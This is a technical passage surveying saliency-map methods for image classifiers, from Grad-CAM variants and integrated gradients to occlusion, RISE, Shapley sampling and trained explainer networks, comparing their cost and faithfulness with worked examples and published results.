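This is HiResCAM without the negative gradients, so it shares the weakness of Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50's last grid. Reaching ResNet-50's 56-cell grid takes most of a full backward pass. Gradients also become noisier further back, so *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) weights the channels by layer-wise relevance propagation instead. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines several layers without gradients, and FG-CAM (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) refines the coarse map by relating each layer to the next finer one.

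CAMERAS uses only the last layer and enlarges the image instead. Jalwana and colleagues run the network on seven sizes of the image, up to about 1,000 pixels across. At the largest size, ResNet-50's last grid is about 32 cells wide. They discard any size at which the predicted class changes. They then resize the activations and gradients to the original image size and average each over the remaining runs. Finally, they multiply the two averages cell by cell, add up the channels and set negative values to zero.

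The main evidence for CAMERAS is the pointing game, a localisation test that counts how often the map's brightest point falls on the named object. With ResNet-50, CAMERAS scored 94.2% on a PASCAL VOC test set and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%. On COCO, a harder collection, the scores were 69.9% and 57.3%. With VGG-16 the difference almost disappeared. CAMERAS scored 86.2% on PASCAL VOC and 55.4% on COCO, while Grad-CAM scored 86.6% and 54.2%.

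On a network with average pooling, every cell in a channel has the same gradient, so multiplying cell by cell adds nothing to CAM. The extra detail comes from the larger copies of the photograph, which are not the image the classifier originally classified. These copies also require more computation, because the number of operations in a convolutional layer grows with the area of the image. If the seven sizes are evenly spaced, the forward passes alone take about 60 times as many operations as classifying the photograph once, roughly twice the total for SmoothGrad with 15 copies.

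### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Feng (2024) describes a group of methods that avoid gradients because gradient-based weights are hard to justify and can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. One of them, Score-CAM, enlarges each channel's activation map to the size of the photograph, multiplies the photograph by it, and runs the network on the result. It uses the class probability for the masked photograph as the channel's weight. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last grid, so one saliency map takes 2,048 forward passes, or about 7,800 billion operations. Because this form of Score-CAM uses the probability, a high weight can also mean that the mask weakened a competing class.

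Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and measures how far the score falls. It can take much less computation than Score-CAM, because a program can keep the activations and rerun only the layers after the grid. Those are the pooling and the linear layer on ResNet-50, and the fully connected layers on VGG-16, which take far more computation.

### Gradients at the pixels

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues takes one backward pass to compute, but it looks noisy because its values change sharply from pixel to pixel. Draelos and Carin argue that this noise stops such maps from being class-specific in practice, even though each is computed for a single class. In Jalwana and colleagues' pointing game on PASCAL VOC, the plain gradient scored 72.3% with ResNet-50, compared with 69.6% for always pointing at the centre of the photograph.

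Saturation is a separate problem, in which the gradient is close to zero even though the score depends on the input. For example, a classifier with one input might have the score f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, since a slight change in x doesn't change the score. Yet the score would be 0 if x were 0, so the whole score depends on x. Something similar can happen when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for a class, because slightly changing any single pixel then has little effect on the score.

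Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner picture by changing the backward pass. At each ReLU, an ordinary backward pass keeps the gradient only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets the gradient to zero unless the gradient arriving from the layer above is positive, so the result is no longer the gradient of the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph nearly identical, and Draelos and Carin cite earlier work showing that the rule partly reconstructs the image. The method also tends to fail tests that randomise a network's weights. Multiplying its map by a Grad-CAM map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which shows details such as stripes and whiskers within the region for "cat". As in FastCAM, the combined map separates classes only at the resolution of the coarse map.

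SmoothGrad keeps the backward pass unchanged and averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Each copy needs a forward and a backward pass. The averaging reduces the static and helps a little with saturation, depending on how much noise the user adds. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes about 2% of copies below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average is 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.16. A SmoothGrad map is therefore incomplete without its noise level. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) applies the same averaging to Grad-CAM++ and loses much of that method's speed.

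### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the target score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and 2. They contribute 6 and 2 to its total of 8. If the layer above has assigned the unit a relevance of 4, the inputs receive 3 and 1, in the same proportion. A pixel's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The calculation takes about as much computation as a backward pass.

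When contributions nearly cancel, the shares can be much larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. For example, contributions of 6 and −5 total 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 6 and −5. A common version, ε-LRP, limits this by adding a small constant to the total. With a constant of 0.1, the shares become 5.45 and −4.55, and about a tenth of the relevance is lost.

Draelos and Carin note that ε-LRP is equivalent to multiplying each input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at every nonlinearity. For ReLU, that ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. On a plain ReLU network, ε-LRP is therefore the gradient times the input when ε is negligible, and it can miss an input whose effect has saturated. For example, a network can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU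 outputs zero, so x receives no relevance. LRP has other rules for dividing relevance, so a reader cannot tell which one produced a map labelled only "LRP".

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with saturation by looking at the gradient along a whole path. The user picks a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the photograph x. Pixel i receives

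IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the values assigned to all the pixels always add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

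The map compares the input with a baseline, so its values depend on which baseline is chosen. For min(x, 1), the integrated gradient would be 0 if the baseline were 1.5 and 2 if it were −1. Each value is correct for its own baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero however much the classifier relies on it, because x_i − x′_i is zero. A black bar pasted over a face would therefore disappear from the map. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels.

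The usual advice is to choose a baseline to which the network gives a score near zero. This is awkward for a detector with only two classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A black image that scores near 0 for "fake" scores near 1 for "real", so the map explains the move away from a confident "real" prediction. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice of baseline an open research question. A user can at least report the baseline's score and check whether a second baseline changes the conclusion.

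A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. The table uses equally spaced points ending at the image itself.

| Steps | Result for min(x, 1), exact answer 1 | Operations on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 38 billion |
| 21 | 0.95 | 160 billion |
| 101 | 0.99 | 768 billion |
| 301 | 0.997 | 2,288 billion |

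*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral within 5%. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared smaller numbers of steps with 300 on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and chose 128. Because of completeness, a user can quickly check the number of steps by adding up the map and comparing the total with the difference in scores. A large gap means there are too few steps, but a small gap is weaker evidence that there are enough, because errors at different pixels can cancel.

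A single step is exact for a ReLU network with no constant terms in its layers. Doubling every pixel value doubles the score of such a network, and the gradient stays the same along the line from black to the image, so one gradient multiplied by the image gives the full integral. But a developer has to build and train the network this way from the start, and such a network cannot represent min(x, 1), which needs a constant.

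Completeness doesn't show that a map divides the score correctly between pixels. Consider f(x, y) = x × y at x = 1 and y = 1, with both baselines at 0. Along the straight line, each input gets 0.5. If the path first raises x and then raises y, x gets 0 and y gets 1, and the total is still 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies the straight-line method with the Aumann–Shapley method, a rule for sharing costs. The same paper cautions that networks with ReLU and max functions may lack the continuous gradient that the theory assumes. For max(x, y), the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the result depends on which side's gradient the software uses.

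*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that every path keeps completeness and the other basic properties of integrated gradients, except possibly the equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. A curved path therefore needs some other justification, such as tests of faithfulness. If the path depends on the network, finding it also adds computation before integration starts.

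## Computing a map by hiding parts of the image

A more direct approach than using gradients is to hide part of the image, run the classifier again and record the change in the score. Unlike gradient methods, this doesn't need access to the inside of the network, so it works on any classifier that returns a score, including one that a company offers only as an online service. However, every altered copy of the image takes another forward pass.

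### Sliding occlusion

The simplest version slides a grey square over the image:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the target score.
2. Cover one square patch with grey and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original one. A positive result means that the patch supported the class.
4. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeat until the patch has covered the whole image.
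5. Give each pixel the average result of the patches that covered it.

A square patch w pixels wide, moved across a square image L pixels wide with a stride of s pixels, has ((L − w)/s + 1)² positions. For a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, strides of 32, 16 and 8 pixels require 49, 169 and 625 passes. A shorter stride makes the map smoother, but each measurement still reflects the effect of hiding a whole 32-pixel patch.

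In an example from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. If the square hides the face but leaves a ball visible, the network predicts "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responds to lettering on the car, but the class probability depends most on the wheel. Strong activation is therefore a poor guide to what affects the class score.

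The user has to choose the patch size before knowing how large the important features are. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, point out that finding a good size may take several complete runs.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many regions at once and fits a simple formula to the results:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
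2. Make random copies with some superpixels greyed out, and run the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select a small number of superpixels (ten in the paper's image example) with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
5. Fit the scores as a weighted sum of the selected superpixels that are visible. The fitted weights are the map.

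The classifier runs once on each copy of the image, often 1,000 times. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time, took about ten minutes.

A weighted sum cannot express that two regions matter only together. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the sampled scores and showing that figure to the user. They also note that no choice of superpixels can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Because superpixels follow edges in the photograph, a LIME map has crisp outlines even if the classifier did not use those edges.

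### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced superpixels with random masks:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and run the classifier.
4. Repeat with N masks and average the masks, weighting each by the class probability it produced.

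The value of pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1/(E[M] × N) × Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ), summed over the masks i = 1 to N.

Here f(I ⊙ M_i) is the probability for the image under mask i, M_i(λ) is that mask's value at the pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the effect of the masks' soft edges, the formula gives the mean prediction when the pixel is visible.

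An irrelevant pixel therefore gets roughly the average score of all the masked copies, not zero. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, tested RISE on photographs of defective industrial parts. The order of the pixels was informative, since a pixel in the defect outranked a nearby pixel outside it with a probability of about 0.92. But the raw values were spread over the whole picture, and only 2.1% of the map's total heat lay in the box around the defect, compared with 1.9% for a random map.

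Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many masks, or 32,000 for ResNet-50. Suppose 2,000 of 4,000 masks leave a given pixel visible, and the scores for those masked images have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of their mean is 0.2/√2000, or about 0.0045, and using 16,000 masks would reduce it to about 0.0022.

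The published formula adds some extra noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. With hard-edged masks and a mean score of 0.6, the error at 4,000 masks would be about 0.0105. Dividing by the actual number removes that noise without more passes.

In a removal test on ResNet-50, the average probability was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding 64-pixel window, where lower is better. Three runs of RISE differed by only about 0.0005, but each run's score is an average over many images. Petsiuk and colleagues also show individual maps with bright background noise, which they attribute partly to using too few masks.

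### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In a saliency map the players are image regions and the payoff is the target score. The exact calculation needs the score for every combination of visible regions, which for 49 regions means about 563 trillion passes. Sampling makes it feasible:

1. Hide every region and record the score.
2. Reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the score when it appears.
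3. Repeat with other orders and average each region's credits.

With 49 regions, each order takes 48 new passes, because all orders share the blank image at the start and the original at the end. A hundred orders take 4,800 passes, plus one for the blank image. The credits always add up to the original score minus the blank score, the same completeness property that integrated gradients has. KernelSHAP instead estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum to the scores of random copies, much as LIME does.

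### Extremal perturbation

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high:

1. Fix the area of the visible region, for example 5% of the image, and blur everything outside it.
2. Start from a mask that shows the whole image and adjust it over 1,600 rounds, using gradients to raise the score while a penalty holds the area at the chosen size.
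3. Repeat for areas of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
4. Report the smallest area whose score reaches a threshold, such as the score of the unaltered image.

Each round needs a forward and a backward pass, so six areas take 9,600 of each. Cooper and colleagues list the method as model-agnostic, but it needs gradients, so it won't work on a service that returns only scores.

By definition, no smaller region reaches the threshold. In practice one might, because the search can miss the best region of a given size and tries only six sizes. A region can also score above the threshold. For one picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

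| Method and setting | Passes for one map | Operations on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 32-pixel patch, stride 32 | 49 | 186 billion |
| Occlusion, stride 16 | 169 | 642 billion |
| Occlusion, stride 8 | 625 | 2,375 billion |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 3,800 billion |
| Shapley sampling, 49 regions, 100 orders | 4,801 | 18,200 billion |
| RISE, 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 30,400 billion |
| Extremal perturbation, six areas | 9,600 forward, 9,600 backward | 73,000 billion |

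### Slow maps as references

Developers often judge a fast map by comparing it with one of these slow ones. The slow map is computed from the classifier's recorded responses, using a procedure that works on networks of any design. For this reason, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control. If a method built for one type of network outperforms RISE, the paper attributes the result to the method's fit with that network. But RISE could also perform worse because its masks were too few or too coarse for small defects.

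Redundant evidence is a more serious problem. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, made three copies of a photograph of two zebras, removing a zebra's head from one and other body parts from the other two. Five networks still gave "zebra" a probability of at least 0.97 on every copy. Removing the head slightly raised ResNet's probability, from 0.9985 to 0.9987. An occlusion map would show the head as unimportant, although the network may well have used it. Switching from probabilities to raw scores did not always solve the problem.

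As an example, an image has three regions, A, B and C, and C does not affect the score. In one case the score is 1 if either A or B is visible, and in the other it is 1 only if both are. Otherwise the score is 0.

| Method | Values for A, B, C if either is enough | Values for A, B, C if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one region at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Show one region at a time | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
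| Weighted sum, all copies counted equally | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |

Hiding one region at a time misses all the evidence in the first case. To fix this, Gu and Tresp score patches on their own, but that misses all the evidence in the second case. Shapley values identify A and B in both cases, but the map doesn't show whether one region would have been enough. LIME's values resemble those in the third row only if σ is large. If σ is small, copies of the image with little hidden dominate the fit, and LIME's values approach those in the top row.

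Extremal perturbation would show A or B in the first case, but not both, since either alone is sufficient. Fong and colleagues also describe a deletion version, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the score most and would have to hide both A and B to lower it. If either of two edited areas gives a forgery detector enough evidence, the first version could highlight only one of them, while the deletion version could highlight both.

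Hiding part of an image can also create evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look to a classifier like a balloon. The score can also fall because the altered image looks strange, rather than because of what was hidden. Blur and average colours produce less obvious artefacts than black squares, but they leave some of the original information.

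The same problem affects the tests. A removal test that blacks out pixels resembles the way RISE makes its map, so RISE has an advantage over methods that don't use blacked-out images. Cooper and colleagues say that, for the same reason, they expected their own method to do well in an insertion test, which restores the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image.

### Hierarchical Perturbation

Most passes in sliding occlusion go to regions that barely affect the score. Cooper and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Perturbation or HiPe, avoids many of them by starting with large patches:

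1. Divide a 224-pixel image into 8 by 8 cells and take every block of 2 by 2 cells, which gives 49 overlapping patches.
2. Replace each patch in turn with its average colour. If the score falls, add the fall to the map over that patch.
3. Find the midpoint between the map's highest and lowest values, and keep only the regions that reach it.
4. Halve the size of the cells and repeat within those regions, until the patches reach a minimum size or no region is left.

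Without step 3, the next two levels would take 225 and 961 passes. HiPe needs fewer passes when the threshold removes more of the image, so it is fastest when the evidence is concentrated in one place.

Cooper and colleagues timed the methods on a desktop graphics card with 1,000 images from COCO and a ResNet-50 network.

| Method | Seconds per map | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
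|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 54.6% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 55.6% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Extremal perturbation | 53.4 | 55.7% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 57.3% | 0.67 | 0.41 |

HiPe was about 28 times as fast as RISE and did slightly worse on two of the three measures. Grad-CAM was about 30 times as fast as HiPe and did better than HiPe on the same two. HiPe is therefore most useful when the classifier's internals are inaccessible or when Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse. The other methods' pointing scores come from earlier papers, so small differences in that column mean little.

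HiPe also has the redundancy problem because it hides one area at a time. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a microwave and an oven whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. RISE can detect such a combination if it has enough masks. HiPe's threshold also causes errors because HiPe stops refining an area with a real but weaker effect once another area dominates the map.

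### Other ways to save passes

Danese and colleagues' method, WaFR, combines a coarse-to-fine search with random masks. On an image larger than the classifier's usual input, it hides each of 16 squares and splits any whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level. It repeats this until the squares are about 8 pixels wide, then uses 127 random masks to rank the rest of the image. On artificial images 8,192 pixels wide with a single target, WaFR needed 188 to 222 passes on average, while occlusion with non-overlapping 8-pixel patches would need more than a million.

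With similar numbers of passes on those images, the brightest point fell on the target at least 99.5% of the time for WaFR, 25% for RISE and 3.6% for HiPe. A single isolated target is an ideal case for a narrowing search. On tissue images of the same width, WaFR scored 52%, 21 points above HiPe. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss redundant evidence and is slower when evidence is widely scattered. On whole pathology slides, Grad-CAM located tumours better than WaFR did.

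For an ordinary 224-pixel photograph, WaFR skips the search and uses 1,024 passes, about an eighth of what RISE uses on ResNet-50. It did better than RISE in the deletion test (0.069 against 0.130) but slightly worse in the insertion test (0.717 against 0.736). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes another alternative to RISE. It uses Sobol indices, which measure how much each region contributes to the variation in the score. In Danese and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the Sobol method also did better than RISE on deletion (0.111) and worse on insertion (0.667).

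Other recent methods search for the best set of regions. A greedy search finds the region that gives the highest score on its own, then the best region to add to it, and so on. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 passes. It can also start badly when two regions matter only together, because neither scores well alone. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TRACE, which samples sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring ones and makes their regions more likely to be chosen in the next round. The user sets the number of passes in advance. TRACE returns the best set it tried, but a better one may exist.

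Superpixels save passes by reducing the number of regions to test. Hiding each of 50 superpixels once takes 50 passes, about as many as occlusion with a stride of 32. RISE and sliding occlusion are particularly well suited to processing the altered copies in batches, since all their masks are set before the first pass. HiPe and WaFR can batch copies only within a level, because each level's results determine which patches to hide next.

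## Training a second network to draw the maps

Developers hide parts of many training images, run the classifier on the masked images, and train a second network, called an explainer network, to predict from the unaltered image which parts matter to the classifier's output. The explainer then needs only one forward pass to map each new image, whereas even the fastest masking methods run the classifier dozens of times.

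### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained the first well-known network of this kind. They define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region shows one seal, including part of its whiskered face, and the classifier is still over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger because it has to include the evidence from all the seals.

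They wanted a single mask that does both jobs. Let M be 1 where the mask selects a pixel and 0 elsewhere, and let f_c be the classifier's probability for the chosen class. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L(M) = −log f_c(only M visible) + λ₃ × f_c(M removed)^λ₄ + λ₂ × AV(M) + λ₁ × TV(M).

- The first term rewards a sufficient region. With only the selected region visible, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3.
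- The second term rewards a destroying region. On ImageNet, λ₃ is 5 and λ₄ is 0.3, so a remaining probability of 0.5 costs 4.1 and one of 0.01 costs 1.3. Without the exponent, 0.01 would cost only 0.05, and training would hardly push it any lower.
- AV is the average value of the mask, so this term favours small masks.
- TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth masks. A rough mask can contain faint speckles that change the classifier's answer without hiding anything a person would notice.

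The published weight for area, 0.001, looks too small. AV can't exceed 1, so a mask over the whole image adds at most 0.001 to the loss, while a fall in the first probability from 0.99 to 0.98 adds 0.01. A developer who implements the formula as printed will probably need a larger weight.

During training, the hidden area is either strongly blurred or replaced with a random colour plus noise, with equal probability, so the network can't adapt to one kind of replacement.

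Dabkowski and Gal's explainer takes an image and a class and produces a mask. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with its weights fixed, extracts features from the image, and further layers turn them into the mask. They trained a separate explainer for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 images each time. The explainer produces more than 100 masks a second on a standard graphics card, whereas an iterative search, which looks for a mask separately for each image, normally takes more than 100 rounds per image. For GoogLeNet, a box around the explainer's mask missed the labelled object in 36.9% of ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 43.1% for an iterative search and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre.

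### A mask for every class

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) presented an explainer that outputs a mask for every class in one pass. Its loss also has a term for keeping the masked region, a term for removing it, and penalties on area and roughness. The removal term differs by rewarding masks for which removing the masked region leaves the classifier uncertain about all classes, not just the chosen one. The area penalty includes a minimum and maximum size for the mask of each class in the picture.

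To test whether the masks were class-specific, they ran VGG-16 on pictures of cats with different masks applied. The average probability of "cat" was 73% for the unmasked pictures.

| Method | "Cat" probability through the cat mask | "Cat" probability through the dog mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 61% | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 44% | 9% |
| RISE | 50% | 42% |
| Same network design, Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 73% | 59% |

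The test thresholds each map at fixed values. This favors maps that are nearly black and white and puts RISE at a disadvantage, because its maps are bright even in irrelevant regions.

### Learning Shapley values without seeing any

An explainer could learn Shapley values from a large set of exact examples, but computing those examples would take far too long. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by using the fact that Shapley values solve a regression problem. Let v(s) be the target score when only the set of regions s is visible. Suppose each region receives a value, and the values must add up to v(all) − v(none). The Shapley values are then the ones that minimise the weighted average, over all sets s, of

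(v(s) − v(none) − sum of the values in s)².

For d regions, a set of k regions has weight (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k regions. In each training step, the developer picks an image, a class and a random set, records the score with that set visible, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

For example, suppose the score is 1 if region A or region B is visible, and 0 otherwise. The regions' values, a and b, must add up to 1. When only A is visible, the error is (1 − a)², which pulls a towards 1. When only B is visible, the error is (1 − b)², which pulls b towards 1. The average error is smallest when a and b are both 0.5. These are the Shapley values, even though the network was never given 0.5 as a target.

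For images, Jethani and colleagues drop the requirement on the sum. At the minimum of the loss, this shifts every region's value by the same amount (in the example, from 0.5 to 1). The order of the regions stays the same, but the map loses completeness. A developer can restore completeness by dividing the excess or shortfall equally among the regions.

The scores for partly hidden images come from a surrogate, a second classifier trained to reproduce the original's predictions when regions are missing. This avoids some of the strange predictions that classifiers make on blacked-out pictures. However, the map then explains the surrogate's predictions, so it applies to the original only as far as the two agree.

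Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, while removing or adding regions in the order given by each map. For removal, where lower is better, FastSHAP scored 0.51, Grad-CAM 0.52, and KernelSHAP with the same surrogate 0.61. For adding regions, where higher is better, FastSHAP scored 0.79, Grad-CAM 0.74 and KernelSHAP 0.82. KernelSHAP ran with its software's default settings, so its estimates may have been far from the exact values.

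Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 runs per image to settle. They trained an explainer with the same kind of loss for classifiers that divide an image into 196 patches, and estimated that one pass of it was as accurate as about 120,000 runs of KernelSHAP. They also proved that

average error ≤ √(2H × (L − L*)),

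where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that the exact values would give, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.85. The error is the straight-line distance between the 196 learned values and the exact ones. If L is 0.01 above L*, the bound is 0.34, which is loose for a score between 0 and 1, and L* is unknown in practice. The proof justifies the training method but doesn't certify any particular map.

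In a removal test on 1,000 X-rays of bones and joints, where lower scores are better, the explainer scored 0.307, RISE with 2,000 masks scored 0.573 and random order scored 0.847. The test somewhat favours the explainer because it hides patches the same way the explainer's training did, while RISE made its maps by blacking patches out.

### P-TAME

*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) uses a small classifier, ResNet-18, to extract features and trains further layers to combine them into a map. The loss rewards masks that preserve the main classifier's own prediction and penalizes area and roughness. It has no term for destroying the prediction.

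Ntrougkas and colleagues compared one pass of P-TAME with 8,000 passes of RISE on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. With only the top 15% of pixels kept, ResNet-50's confidence fell less with P-TAME (77.5% on average) than with RISE (82.1%). When they removed pixels in order of importance, however, the classifier kept its original prediction more often with P-TAME (26.1% against 23.4%), which suggests a worse ranking. They attribute this mainly to resolution, since P-TAME's 3,136 values are harder to rank than RISE's 49. The lack of a destroying term may also contribute, because P-TAME's training never measures the effect of removing the marked region.

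### When training saves time

Suppose, with invented figures, that training an explainer takes 20 hours (72,000 seconds), a slow map takes 12 seconds and a learned map takes 0.02 seconds. Each learned map saves 11.98 seconds, so the explainer saves time overall after about 6,000 images (72,000 / 11.98).

Published times differ widely. The supplement to *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports times for 1,000 COCO pictures, and Jethani and colleagues report times for 1,000 Imagenette pictures, both with ResNet-50 classifiers.

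| Comparison | Training | Alternative, per image | Explainer, per image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20 hours | 12 s | 0.02 s | 6,000 |
| Stalder and colleagues against RISE | Up to 48 hours | 13.3 s | 0.047 s | Up to 13,000 |
| Stalder and colleagues against Grad-CAM | Up to 48 hours | 0.09 s | 0.047 s | Up to 4 million |
| FastSHAP against KernelSHAP | 2.4 hours | 65 s | 0.0024 s | 135 |
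| FastSHAP against Grad-CAM | 2.4 hours | 0.018 s | 0.0024 s | 560,000 |

An explainer can therefore quickly make up for its training time if the alternative is a masking method, but rarely if Grad-CAM would be good enough. The totals also leave out failed attempts and tuning. Ntrougkas and colleagues trained P-TAME in one pass through 1.28 million pictures, but choosing the weights in its loss took 20 trials, each as long as that pass. Covert and colleagues needed about 19 hours of training for Imagenette and 60 for the X-rays. A developer might still accept spending more time overall if each map has to appear immediately.

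### Does the explainer only outline objects?

After training, an explainer predicts from the image alone which regions the classifier uses. For most competent classifiers, the outline of the named object is a good guess, so the explainer could draw the object even when the classifier relied on something else in that image.

Dabkowski and Gal ran into a form of this problem. When they always supplied the correct class during training, the network ignored the class and masked the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty in those cases, so that the best response was an empty mask. However, this correction relies on the picture's labels rather than the classifier's scores, so the network learns to leave the mask empty for a class missing from the labels even if the classifier gave that class a high score. The network may therefore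 produce a blank map when it is used to explain a classifier's mistake.

Their tests don't rule out object outlining either, and a localisation test rewards it directly. In another test, they cropped each picture to the marked region and ran the classifier on the crop, giving lower (better) scores to small crops that kept a high probability. The explainer scored 0.318, but boxes that people had drawn around the objects without consulting the classifier scored 0.284. The explainers for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 produced very similar masks. The two classifiers may use the same regions, or the features that the explainers share may lead both explainers to outline the same objects.

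Dabkowski and Gal accept that their network may have biases of its own, but report that these did not seem to harm its performance. They also trained an explainer from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, and obtained clear masks. The method therefore doesn't need a pretrained network, but the masks may still be unfaithful, since a network can learn to outline objects from scratch.

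Stalder and colleagues also trained their explainer from random weights, so that it would not already know object outlines from earlier training. But they chose which masks to keep by the pictures' labels, not by the classifier's predictions. They argue that this helps with objects the classifier misses, and assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training pictures. Some masks were strongest for a class the classifier did not rank first. Stalder and colleagues suggest that in these cases the explainer may have learned to detect the object better than the classifier. Such a mask is useful for finding objects but misleading as an explanation of the classifier's prediction.

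Two examples also suggest that the explainer's masks reflect the classifier. In one picture, the mask for "train" included the tracks, as did the maps from methods that queried the classifier on that picture. This counts against the idea that the explainer draws only objects. In another picture, the explainer marked a region for "bottle" although there was no bottle, and the classifier had given "bottle" a probability of over 60%. This evidence is weaker, because two networks trained on similar pictures could independently mistake the same thing for a bottle.

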